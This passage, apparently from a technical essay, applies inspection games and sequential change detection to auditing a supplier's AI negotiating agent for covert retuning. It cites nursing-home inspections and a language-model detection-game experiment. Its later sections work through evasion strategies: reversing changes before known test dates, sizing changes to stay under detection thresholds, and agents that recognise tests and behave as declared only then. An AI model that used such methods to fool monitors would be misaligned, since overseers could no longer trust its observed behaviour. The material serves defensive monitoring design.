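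The manufacturer could similarly have an outside auditor read the full history of the agent's settings once a year and find any change made since the last audit. Between audits, the manufacturer would run one ordinary test of power w. In Avenhaus's version, the violator gains in proportion to the time before detection and then incurs a fixed penalty.

Without an interim test, the supplier retunes the agent right after the audit and earns 52 × 5 = 260 before it pays 80. How much an interim test shortens the detection delay depends on whether the supplier can tell that the test has taken place.

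Take the case in which it can. Measure time as a share of the year, and let the interim test come at time t. A supplier that retunes at the start is caught at t with probability w and otherwise at the end, so the expected delay is wt + (1 − w). A supplier that waits until the test is over has a delay of 1 − t. An early test leaves a long safe stretch after it, while a late one gives a change made at the start more time to earn. The manufacturer's best date makes the two delays equal:

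t = w/(1 + w), with an expected delay of 1/(1 + w).

A perfect test is best run in the middle of the year, which limits the expected delay to half a year. A test with a power of 0.5 is best run one third of the way through the year, in week 17, which limits the expected delay to two thirds of a year. The weaker test has to come earlier because it often misses a change made at the start of the year, so it does less to deter one. In equilibrium, the supplier retunes the agent at the start of the year with probability 1/(1 + w), where w is the test's power, and otherwise right after the test, so the manufacturer gains nothing by moving the date.

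If the supplier cannot tell whether the test has happened, the manufacturer should choose the date at random. A test that detects a change at time t saves the rest of the year, 1 − t, so late tests save less. To make every starting date equally good for the supplier, the manufacturer must make later dates more likely in proportion, with a probability density of 1/(w(1 − t)). The probabilities add up to 1 at t = 1 − e^(−w), so the test never comes later than that. The expected delay is then

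e^(−w),

whenever the supplier starts within that stretch of the year. For a perfect test this is 0.37 of the year, compared with 0.50 when the supplier sees the test.

The table also shows the longest interval between thorough audits that still deters a change worth 5 a week. With no interim test, this interval is 16 weeks.

| Power of interim test | Longest expected delay if supplier sees the test | Longest expected delay if it does not | Weeks between audits, test seen | Weeks between audits, test not seen |
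|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 24 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 32 | 43 |

Secrecy helps the manufacturer much more when the test is powerful. Hiding a perfect test lets the manufacturer extend the time between audits by 11 weeks, while hiding a test with a power of 0.5 adds about two weeks. None of these arrangements deters the supplier if audits happen only once a year.

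Avenhaus credits Diamond (1982) with the solution for hidden inspections, which covers any number of interim inspections that raise no false alarms. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002) extended Diamond's single-inspection model to imperfect inspections.

One inequality in Avenhaus's paper is reversed. For hidden inspections, he writes that the state violates the treaty when the ratio of the penalty to a full year's gain exceeds e^(−w), which would mean that larger penalties cause violations. His payoff formula implies that the state violates when the ratio is below e^(−w), which also fits his remark that hiding the inspection lowers the penalty needed for compliance. The table uses the corrected version.

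Avenhaus was very surprised that changing what the inspected party can see turns a fixed date into a random one. He concluded that even someone who has studied many inspection problems can hardly predict the solution of a slightly modified one. The testing schedule also matters. Noticing the interim test helps the supplier only because it then knows that no other test will come before the audit, so under constant random testing it makes no difference whether the supplier notices the tests.

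### How exact the date has to be

When testing can deter the supplier by a comfortable margin, the manufacturer does not need to find the exact best date to test. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) treats violations as deterred if the inspected party expects a lower payoff from breaking the rule than from keeping it. A range of dates can satisfy this condition, and Avenhaus, following Kilgour, calls that range the cone of deterrence.

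Suppose the audits are 20 weeks apart and the supplier can see an interim test with a power of 0.5. If the test came before week 4, a change made just after it would run safely for more than 16 weeks. If it came after week 12, a change made at the start would run for more than 16 weeks on average. Any date from week 4 to week 12 deters the supplier by keeping both periods to 16 weeks or less, and the best date is near the end of week 7.

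The sequential model in *Playing for time* (2005) has equilibria in which the inspected party either complies with certainty or violates with certainty. In the weekly game the manufacturer could stop testing, but here both sides have agreed to the inspections in advance, so no violations are needed to give the inspector a reason to carry them out.

Krieger examined the case where an inspector can come only on certain dates. If a perfect, hidden interim test can take place only at the end of the first, second or third quarter, the manufacturer should choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which gives the supplier an expected delay of 0.458 of the year. With seven evenly spaced dates the expected delay falls to 0.410, and with 100 dates to 0.371, close to the limit of 0.368. About a dozen possible dates therefore provide most of the benefit of surprise, and access to the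 agent at any hour would add little.

The same mathematics applies to accidental failures. Krieger notes that reliability engineers used a variant of this game to schedule checks on equipment that might fail unnoticed, under a pessimistic assumption about when it would fail. The schedule therefore also limits the detection delay if the model provider accidentally changes the supplier's agent.

### Deadlines for detection

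The interim model treats every week of delay as equally harmful. Nuclear inspectors also have deadlines, because they cannot prevent a state from building a weapon if they discover the diversion after it has built one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components. Its traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

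Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) report that the IAEA and its European counterpart, EURATOM, took a strong interest in unannounced interim inspections in the European Union.

The manufacturer has its own deadlines for finding a change. Each spring, for example, it may use the past month's prices to decide which suppliers to keep, and a change it discovers after that decision has already done most of its damage. Testing often enough to deter changes does not guarantee finding one before the deadline. If each test has a power of 0.5, testing at random times, on average every eight weeks, finds a change within four weeks only 22% of the time and within a quarter 56% of the time.

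To have a 90% chance of detecting the change within four weeks, the manufacturer would have to test at random times, on average about once every six days. Testing once a week on a fixed day raises the chance to 94%, because random tests sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. If the change stays in place, a regular schedule therefore needs fewer tests to meet a deadline.

### Fixed or random dates

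Fixed and random test dates deter equally well when the supplier cannot hide the change. If a perfect test comes every 16 weeks, the supplier does best to retune right after a test. It then gains 5 a week for 16 weeks and incurs a penalty of 80, so it breaks even. A test with a power of 0.5 has to come every eight weeks, which is also the average interval needed with random dates. Discounting slightly shortens the interval needed on a fixed schedule, because the penalty always comes at the end of the interval. At a discount rate of 1% a week, a perfect test has to come every 14.8 weeks.

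The comparison between fixed and random tests changes if retuning can end the firms' relationship sooner. Suppose the higher prices give the manufacturer a 5% chance each week of leaving for another supplier, without ever learning why prices rose. If it leaves, the supplier escapes the penalty. A distant test date therefore deters the supplier less, and perfect tests on fixed dates have to come every 11.8 weeks. Random tests still need to come only every 16 weeks on average, because some of them come early.

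Now suppose that retuning prolongs the relationship. The two firms are negotiating a new contract, and the old prices, which favour the supplier by 5 a week, stay in force until they agree. Honest talks have a 5% chance of ending each week, but a retuned agent can stall indefinitely. A perfect test every 16 weeks on average deters stalling whether the dates are fixed or random. But fixed dates require fewer tests, with an average of 0.82 before honest talks end, compared with 1.25 for random dates. Honest talks often end before the first fixed date, in which case the manufacturer pays for no tests, while a stalling agent will still be negotiating on that date.

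Another reason for fixed dates is that inspections provide information as well as deterrence. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality rises and falls over time. The firm can make good quality more likely through hidden effort, and its profit depends on its reputation. Each inspection reveals the current quality to the public.

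If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, it should inspect at random with the same probability at every moment, which motivates the firm at the lowest cost. If it mainly wants to know the firm's quality, and the firm has little reason to slack, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because quality has little time to change between inspections that are close together. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection and aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours as an example of fixed reviews.

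When both purposes matter, the best policy in their model gives each firm a fixed "holiday" from inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the rest to a pool where each faces the same constant chance of inspection. A firm that passes an inspection starts another holiday.

The manufacturer also wants both to discourage deliberate retuning and to learn about accidental changes so that it can adjust. But an inspection holiday is better suited to maintaining a reputation than to testing an AI agent. Varas and colleagues assume that quality persists, so effort during the holiday still affects the next inspection, whereas a setting on an agent need not persist.

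### Changes that the supplier can reverse

If the manufacturer tests every eight weeks on a known date, the supplier can retune the agent for seven weeks and restore the declared policy for the eighth. It earns 35 in each cycle and passes every test, so it never pays the penalty, however large. Testing every two weeks would still leave the agent retuned half of the time.

A supplier can easily reverse even a change that took weeks of training, because it can keep both versions of the model and switch between them. A factory that has diverted uranium, by contrast, has to return the material to reverse the diversion.

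When a test can find only a change that is in place at the time of the test, the condition rwB > g has to hold at every moment, not just on average. In the trading example, the rate of testing must never fall below 0.125 a week. Any testing above that rate is wasted, so a constant rate deters the supplier with the fewest tests. If the supplier knew that there would be no tests for four weeks, it could gain 20 by making a change for that period.

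Tests on fixed dates can work again if they check for past changes. With a record of every change to the agent's settings, kept where the supplier cannot alter it, an auditor could find a change that lasted only a week, as the annual audit in the interim model does. The record must cover prompts and routing as well as weights.

Random testing sometimes leaves long gaps between tests. At an average of one test every eight weeks, 8% of gaps exceed 20 weeks, and an accidental change could go unnoticed for all of that time. The manufacturer can limit gaps to 20 weeks by always testing when that long has passed since the last test. This requires about 9% more tests and does not weaken deterrence, because the random tests continue at the same rate until then. Since the rule only adds tests, it is safe even if the supplier knows it, unlike a holiday from testing.

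### Predictable inspections in nursing homes

The best evidence on the effects of predictability comes from a study of US nursing homes, *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026). The law requires unannounced inspections of these homes at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. But 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home that has just been inspected knows it is safe for months. In all nine regulatory programmes whose timing Gandhi and colleagues plotted, including those for mines, public housing and New York restaurants, the time since the last inspection helps to predict the next.

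Regulators usually observe compliance only when they inspect, so it is hard to know what happens in between. Nursing homes, however, submit daily payroll records, and Medicare data show when patients die. Gandhi and colleagues combined staffing hours with measures of care, such as how many patients received antipsychotic drugs, into one index of effort. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections and adjusted for differences between calendar weeks.

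Effort stayed above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It then fell to a low, flat level and rose again from about week 35, as the next inspection became likely. Patients' survival over the following four weeks showed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort went with a 5.4% fall in deaths.

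Several checks suggest that inspection risk caused the pattern. In states with shorter inspection cycles, effort rose sooner. Patients' predicted survival, based on their health before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, so the homes were not simply admitting healthier patients at some points in the cycle.

Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of how a home chooses its effort each week and simulated other inspection schedules. The number of inspections is the same throughout the table. "Information" is the share of uncertainty about a home's quality that inspections remove, assuming the regulator already knows the home's long-run average.

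| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Same week of every cycle | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Equally likely every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Making inspections fully unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections would save with the current timing. This is because effort rises with inspection risk but at a decreasing rate, so moving some of the risk from the late weeks to the early ones adds more effort early than it removes later. More frequent inspections also help more when they are unpredictable. In the simulations, a 25% increase saves another 226 lives with the current timing and 247 with random timing.

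Surprise timing gives the regulator slightly less information, because some homes go longer between inspections. The regulator would prefer the current timing only if it valued each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year.

The cycle in effort and survival appears in the data, but the number of lives saved by random timing is simulated, since no regulator in the study used a fully random schedule. Surprise tests should help more with an AI agent. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that nursing homes find it costly to change their effort quickly, because they have to recruit staff, pay overtime or cut shifts. Some of the effort made for an inspection therefore spreads into the weeks before it. The supplier can switch its agent in a moment, so a predictable test need not improve the agent's behaviour on any other day. If the manufacturer timed its tests like the nursing-home inspections,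 with almost no risk of a test for 35 weeks, the supplier could earn 175 in each cycle before it had to be careful.

### Audits with known and secret dates

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates the problem for companies that must report regularly on their own systems, as large online platforms do under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In each of 12 rounds, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1. If the auditor audits that round, it learns the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap between the two figures is larger than sampling error could produce.

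One simulated company overstates its figure by 0.05 in every round. Another does so only in rounds that it knows the auditor will skip. When the auditor tests every third round, it catches the first company at the first audit and never catches the second. Drawing four audit dates at random does not help if the auditor then publishes them.

Keeping the dates secret removes the advantage. Burnat and Davidson tried two simple strategies for a company that knows how the auditor draws the dates but not which dates were drawn. A company that overstates every time is caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guesses the dates and reports honestly on those is caught after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 simulated runs. The manufacturer's sealed schedule depends on the same secrecy.

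An auditor that reacts to suspicion can still be fooled if the dates of its first audits are public. One policy in the benchmark audits two known rounds and, if it finds a suspicious gap, audits every round that follows. This halves the constant overstater's total misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with an audit every third round. The company that knows the dates shows no gap in the two known rounds, so it never triggers the extra audits.

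These results illustrate the reasoning for keeping test dates secret, but they do not measure how real companies behave. Burnat and Davidson programmed each strategy in advance, and their companies have no profits or penalties to weigh. The company that knows the dates escapes detection because it is programmed to be honest whenever the auditor checks.

The simulation also shows that better timing doesn't help when a report is based on too few cases. Another company overstates its figure by the same 0.05 but bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor's allowance for sampling error then grows from about 0.03 to almost 0.10, which is larger than the overstatement. Audits on fixed, random or suspicion-driven dates all miss this company, and Burnat and Davidson prove that even auditing every round would miss such a case. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases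 catches the company at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had only a few cases to report. The manufacturer faces the same limit if the supplier allows it only a handful of probes per test, because the power of each test may then be close to zero whatever the date.

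## How large a change a strategic rival would make

The models so far treat retuning as all or nothing, but a real supplier can also choose the size of the change. A smaller one earns less per deal, but it looks more like normal behaviour, so the manufacturer takes longer to detect it.

A test frequency that deters a full-size change may therefore fail to deter a smaller one. In the original weekly game, the gain is 20, the penalty is 80, and the test has a power of 50% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the test's scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that a change half as large earns half as much and shifts the scores half as far. The test's power against this smaller change is 21%. If the manufacturer tests in 41% of weeks, the full change loses money, but the half-size change earns an average of 2.4 a week. The manufacturer would have to test in 54% of weeks to deter the half-size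 change.

However, in the weekly game the manufacturer judges each test on its own. A small change that stays in place slightly affects the replies every week, and the manufacturer can combine the evidence from all the weeks.

### Adding up the evidence

Repeating an ordinary test until it comes out positive does not work. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 52 weekly tests of an honest supplier have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured a similar problem in software that monitors the quality of a language model's answers. A common method, which repeats a 5% test whenever a new observation arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

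To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole year, the manufacturer would have to lower each weekly test's false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Each test's chance of detecting the full change would then fall to 7%. Even with a test every week, the manufacturer would need about 14 weeks on average to detect the full change and more than 80 to detect the half-size one. A test that pools the evidence from all weeks can detect them in about three and ten weeks, respectively.

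A *sequential* test, like the behavioural test of Richter and colleagues, can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald introduced the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It needs a description of the agent's declared policy and a description of the suspected change.

Suppose the declared policy concedes a small discount in 50% of replies, and the suspected change lowers this to 40%. For each reply, the tester divides the reply's probability under the changed policy by its probability under the declared one, and keeps a running product of these ratios. A refusal multiplies the product by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a concession multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The tester reports a change when the product reaches 20.

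A limit of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. If the supplier is honest, the total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. This gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the tester uses a limit of 1/α.

If the supplier has made the change, the total tends to grow. The average growth of its natural logarithm per reply is the *KL divergence* of the changed policy from the declared one, a measure of how much evidence each reply gives of a change. Here it is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 0.02. The tester has to reach log 20, or about 3, which takes about 150 replies. No sequential test that obeys the same false alarm limit and is certain to detect the change eventually can be faster on average than

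log(1/α) / KL divergence.

| Concession rate falls from 50% to | KL divergence | Replies needed at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 149 |
| 45% | 0.0050 | 598 |
| 49% | 0.00020 | 14,978 |

Halving a small change roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it, because the divergence grows with the square of the change. The false alarm limit matters much less. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number of replies needed by only 2.3. Changes to a whole model can also vary in size, and Chauvin and colleagues represent an update as a step of adjustable length in the model's weights.

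### When the date of the change is unknown

Wald's test assumes that any change was present from the first observation. If the supplier stays honest for 1,000 replies and then lowers the concession rate to 40%, the logarithm of the total will have fallen to about −20 before the change. The tester would then need about 1,160 more replies to detect it, instead of 149.

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with a method called CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). The tester adds up the logarithms but resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long honest period cannot hide a later change. This is equivalent to testing every possible starting date for the change and keeping the strongest result.

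A CUSUM test will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the tester sets the average time between false alarms, γ, instead of a lifetime false alarm rate. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the shortest possible worst-case detection delay approaches log γ divided by the KL divergence as γ grows, and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, not just large ones. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts both results.

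If the manufacturer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 replies, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 460 replies for the fall from 50% to 40%. The formula overestimates the delay at this scale. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses exact formulas for a continuous version of the problem, which give a delay of only about 220 replies.

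### The sequential detection game

Since smaller changes last longer, the supplier has to weigh the gain per reply against the number of replies. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, model this choice as a game between the owner of a language model and a monitor. The owner first picks a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible response to each prompt. The game then repeats three steps:

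1. A random prompt arrives, and the model answers it according to the owner's policy.
2. The monitor sees the prompt and the answer and updates a sequential test. The chance that the test ever accuses an owner who kept the declared policy must not exceed α.
3. If the test reports a change, the deployment ends. Otherwise the next prompt arrives.

Each response earns the owner a reward, which can be negative, and the owner keeps the total up to the moment of detection. The monitor loses 1 for every response until then, so it wants to detect a change as soon as possible.

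The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the owner can gain only by changing the model, because the declared policy earns a negative average reward and some other policy earns a positive one. If the declared policy earned a positive reward, the owner could keep it, avoid detection and collect rewards forever. The second is that for every changed policy, the monitor has a test that detects it in a finite time on average.

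The monitor's best reply to any policy is a likelihood-ratio test for that exact policy. The owner's expected total is the average reward per response multiplied by the expected number of responses, or

average reward × log(1/α) / KL divergence.

Because the owner cannot influence α, it picks the policy with the most reward per unit of KL divergence. Harris and colleagues call the highest achievable ratio β*. In equilibrium, the owner plays a policy that achieves this ratio and the monitor tests for that policy. The owner's total gain is β* × log(1/α).

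The equilibrium policy multiplies the declared probability of each response by exp(reward/β*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Developers get policies of the same form when they fine-tune a model to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, a penalty that keeps the two models close. They usually choose β by trial and error, whereas the game determines it.

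The monitor can work out what to test for without seeing the owner's settings, as long as it knows the declared policy and the reward. It trains a model with a trial value of β and checks whether the average reward exceeds β times the divergence. If it does, the trial value is too low; otherwise, it is too high. Each round halves the range of possible values.

Harris and colleagues derive the equilibrium for very small α. At ordinary values of α, their result is an approximation, because the evidence can jump past the limit instead of landing exactly on it.

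### The best size in a simple case

An invented example illustrates the owner's choice. Suppose each message from the supplier's agent earns the supplier z more than usual, where z can be negative. Under the declared policy, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Retuning shifts the mean to x and costs the supplier 0.1 per message, so its average gain per message is x − 0.1. The KL divergence is x²/2. The values in the table are for a false alarm rate of 5% and a manufacturer that tests for the right shift.

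| Shift x | Average gain per message | KL divergence | Messages until detection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 416 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 266 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 150 | 15.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 67 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 |

The supplier's best shift is 0.2, twice the cost per message. At that shift, the supplier gains 0.1/0.02 = 5 per unit of divergence, so β* = 5 and the total gain is 5 × 3 = 15.

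In the game of Harris and colleagues, detection only ends the deployment, so the owner always retunes. If detection also carries a penalty of more than 15 for the supplier, no shift in the table is worthwhile. A fixed penalty affects whether retuning is worthwhile, but not which size of shift is best. In practice the penalty should be nearer 17, because the last message can push the gain past 15 and an honest supplier also has a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, the supplier could gain about 23 before detection, and with a rate of 0.1%, about 35.

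The manufacturer does not have to guess the size of the shift correctly. When it tests for a shift of 0.2, a message worth z adds 0.2z − 0.02 to the evidence, which is one fifth of the supplier's net gain from that message, z − 0.1. The evidence therefore reaches the limit of 3 when the supplier's accumulated gain reaches 15. A supplier that shifts by 0.5 gains that much after about 37 messages, and one that shifts by 0.15 after about 300. Harris and colleagues show in their proof that, against the equilibrium test, every policy that the test eventually detects earns about the same total.

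This breaks down if a single message can earn far more than 15, as with the framework contract negotiated in one afternoon.

### Why the cost per message matters

Without the cost of 0.1, a shift of x earns x per message for about 6/x² messages, so the total gain is about 6/x. This total has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the shift gets smaller.

| Shift x, with no cost | Messages until detection | Total gain |
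|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |

The assumption that the declared policy earns a negative reward rules this out. Harris and colleagues prove that if rewards have no heavier tails than a bell curve, β* is at most the variance of the reward divided by twice the honest policy's average loss. In the example this limit is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5, which equals the value found above. If the average loss per message fell to 0.01, β* would rise to 50 and the manufacturer would need a penalty of about 150.

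Harris and colleagues suggest that the cost could represent the money, time and effort spent on training. But a one-off training cost would not solve the problem, because subtracting a fixed sum from 6/x still leaves a total that grows without limit as x shrinks. The cost has to recur with every message, for example through extra computing or lost business. A supplier that edits one line of a prompt may have no such cost.

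The manufacturer can also limit the total by keeping the contract short. If the contract covers only 500 messages, the supplier can gain at most about 55, even without a cost, because a large shift would not last for all 500 messages and a small one would earn too little in that time.

Periodic false alarms also limit the damage a rival can do. Ramtin and colleagues study an adversary who knows a CUSUM detector's false alarm rate and uses it to choose the size of the change. Even an honest agent triggers an alarm after γ observations on average, so no change can last longer than that on average. They measure damage as the size of the change multiplied by the detection delay, and find that it grows at most in proportion to the square root of γ. With γ = 10,000, the maximum from their formulas is about 77 in the units of the example.

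A manufacturer that wants 100 times fewer false alarms must therefore accept ten times as much possible damage. If an honest supplier also pays the penalty for every false alarm, the necessary penalty rises from 77 to about 150, because a tiny change adds little to the number of alarms the supplier would face anyway.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extend the analysis to observations that arrive one at a time. They prove that Lorden's formula no longer holds if the change becomes smaller as γ grows. The delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. A manufacturer that used Lorden's formula and assumed a fixed size of change would underestimate the delay in detecting a change by a supplier that adapts to the test.

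### An auditing experiment

Harris and colleagues tried their test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). They had in mind a company that hosts an open model and earns a profit on every token, so it can make more money by retuning the model to write longer answers.

In every round the model continued the words "Once upon a time", and the reward was the length of the text. The researchers lowered all rewards so that the original model earned slightly less than zero on average. This shortfall, called the margin, plays the same role as the cost per message. The owner and the monitor then each trained a model separately. The monitor knew the original model and the reward, but not the owner's retuned model.

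The table compares three tests at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The first uses the owner's exact retuned model, which a real monitor would not know. The second is the monitor's own equilibrium test. The third averages the likelihood ratios for a range of possible retuned models. Each entry gives the average number of responses until detection, followed by the false alarm rate, over 100 trials.

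| Model and margin | Owner's model known | Monitor's test | Average over many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00; 0% | 1.08; 0% | 1.02; 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49; 4% | 6.61; 6% | 20.36; 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89; 3% | 5.31; 1% | 9.47; 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75; 4% | 4.40; 3% | 6.23; 9% |

With Llama, the monitor's test was faster than the averaging test and raised fewer false alarms. As predicted, when the margin rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the β that the training procedure found fell from 0.093 to 0.060, which allows a larger change, and the monitor detected the change sooner.

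The results fit the theory less well on the speed of the test. The owner and the monitor arrived at the same β in every setting, so the theory predicts that the monitor's test should need only as many responses as a test built with knowledge of the owner's model. With Llama, it needed about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many. The prediction assumes perfect training, but two real training runs with the same β produce different models.

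The averaging test should also have kept its false alarm rate below 5%, because an average of fair bets is still a fair bet. Its rate of 20% in 100 trials is too high to be chance, so the likelihoods may have contained numerical errors. The monitor's 6% rate is well within chance variation.

Every test detected the changes within about 20 responses, and most did so within seven. A response could run to 2,048 tokens, so even one contained a lot of evidence. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can prepare a useful test without seeing the retuned model, but not how the game works when a change is small enough to go undetected for hundreds of responses. It also used only one prompt, whereas a negotiating agent faces a new situation in almost every message.

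### What the manufacturer would need to know

The monitor in the game sees every message from the agent for free. The manufacturer may have to pay for each message it scores, and it cannot see what the agent tells other customers. If it can score only one message in ten, and the supplier cannot tell which, detection takes ten times as many messages. The supplier's total gain in the simple case then rises from 15 to 150, and the necessary penalty rises with it.

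The simple formulas also treat responses as independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that responses from deployed models rarely are, because users react to earlier answers and the mix of prompts changes over time. In a negotiation, one refusal changes the probability of another. A tester can allow for this by calculating the probability of each reply given everything said before it. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe Tze Leung Lai's proof that CUSUM still achieves the shortest delay for large γ with such data, as long as the evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. But if the test ignores the prompts, a seasonal surge in urgent orders could look like a change in the agent.

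#### Tests without known probabilities

Harris and colleagues could calculate the probability of every response because they had both models. The manufacturer has neither the supplier's weights nor its prompt, but it can use a betting test like the one Li describes, which requires only a score between 0 and 1 and the average score under the declared policy.

For example, the manufacturer could score how strongly each reply raises the price of an urgent order. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each reply, bets part of its money that the score will be above the declared average. It wins in proportion to the difference if the score is higher and loses if it is lower. As long as the agent keeps to the declared average, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The manufacturer may use past replies to set each bet, but not the reply it is betting on. This test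 is usually slower than a likelihood-ratio test designed for the exact change.

If the manufacturer uses a language model to assign the scores, that model can change too. Li's remedy is to have the scoring model regularly re-rate a fixed set of examples that people have already scored, and to use a second betting test to check whether its ratings have changed. A change in the supplier's agent cannot affect these ratings, so any change in them must come from the scoring model.

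Li tried this with two real changes to a scoring model. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method identified the scoring model as the cause in all 60 runs. When the scoring instructions became stricter, it did so in 110 of the 120 runs in which the change also disturbed the main test. In the other ten, its result could have led the manufacturer to accuse an honest supplier. To prevent this, the check on the scoring model must gather evidence faster than the main test.

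*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers another test, which compares what each player earned in a round with what a different action would have earned against the same opponents. Evidence against equilibrium play builds up when the other action would have earned more. The manufacturer could use this test without knowing the response probabilities, but would have to know the supplier's payoffs.

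#### When the supplier's aim is unclear

In the experiment, the monitor knew that the owner wanted longer answers. The manufacturer might guess wrong and test for higher prices on urgent orders when the supplier has retuned the agent to offer worse delivery terms. The test would then produce no more evidence of a change than it would with an honest agent.

Tartakovsky and colleagues describe Lai's approach to an unknown change, which is to average the likelihood ratios for many possible changes. If the manufacturer gives equal weight to ten possible changes and one of them is correct, the likelihood ratio for that one has to reach at most 200 instead of 20. In the simple case, this raises the number of messages from 150 to at most about 265. Testing for ten possible changes instead of one therefore less than doubles the delay, but the list still has to include something close to the real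 change.

### Changes too small to detect

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proves that monitoring with any finite precision will miss some sufficiently small changes to a model's weights, but does not calculate how small they must be. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that even the most powerful statistical audit of a single reported sequence cannot reliably detect one kind of billing manipulation, although pooling evidence across many queries may limit that manipulation.

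The manufacturer can deter profitable changes without detecting every change. In the simple case, a shift of 0.1 or less earns the supplier nothing after costs, so the equilibrium test does not need to detect it, and may never do so. If retuning costs nothing per message, small shifts are profitable, and the manufacturer has to rely on a contract with an end date or on a penalty large enough for the number of false alarms it accepts.

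## Agents that can tell a test from real use

Even a large change can go undetected if the agent recognises a test and follows the declared policy until the test ends. The calculations so far assume that the agent treats a probe exactly like a real negotiation. Let t be the probability that a retuned agent recognises a test and behaves as declared throughout. The test can find the change only in the remaining cases, so its power falls from w to

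w × (1 − t).

In the weekly game, the overall chance of detection must still exceed 20%, and the test still has a power of 0.5 against an agent that does not recognise it.

| Tests the agent recognises (t) | Remaining power | Weeks with a test needed to deter | Penalty needed if the manufacturer tests every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 30 |
| 40% | 30% | 67% | 47 |
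| 60% | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| 80% | 10% | Impossible | 180 |
| 95% | 2.5% | Impossible | 780 |

Above 60%, no frequency of weekly testing deters a supplier that faces a penalty of 80.

Whether more probes help depends on how the agent recognises them. The earlier test with 57 probes has a power of 68% against a change that affects 2% of situations. If the agent judges each probe separately and recognises 60% of them, the power falls to 37%, but the manufacturer can restore it by sending about 143 probes. If the agent instead recognises the tester's account, it recognises all the probes or none. With a 60% chance of recognition, the power is 27%, and no number of probes can raise it above 40%.

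A long conversation can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Suppose each probe has a 2% chance of revealing the test, after which the agent behaves as declared for the rest of the conversation. The power of 57 probes then falls to 45%, and adding more probes could not raise it above 49%. The manufacturer is more likely to detect a change if it spreads its probes over many short conversations, provided the supplier cannot link them.

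### Volkswagen's diesel cars

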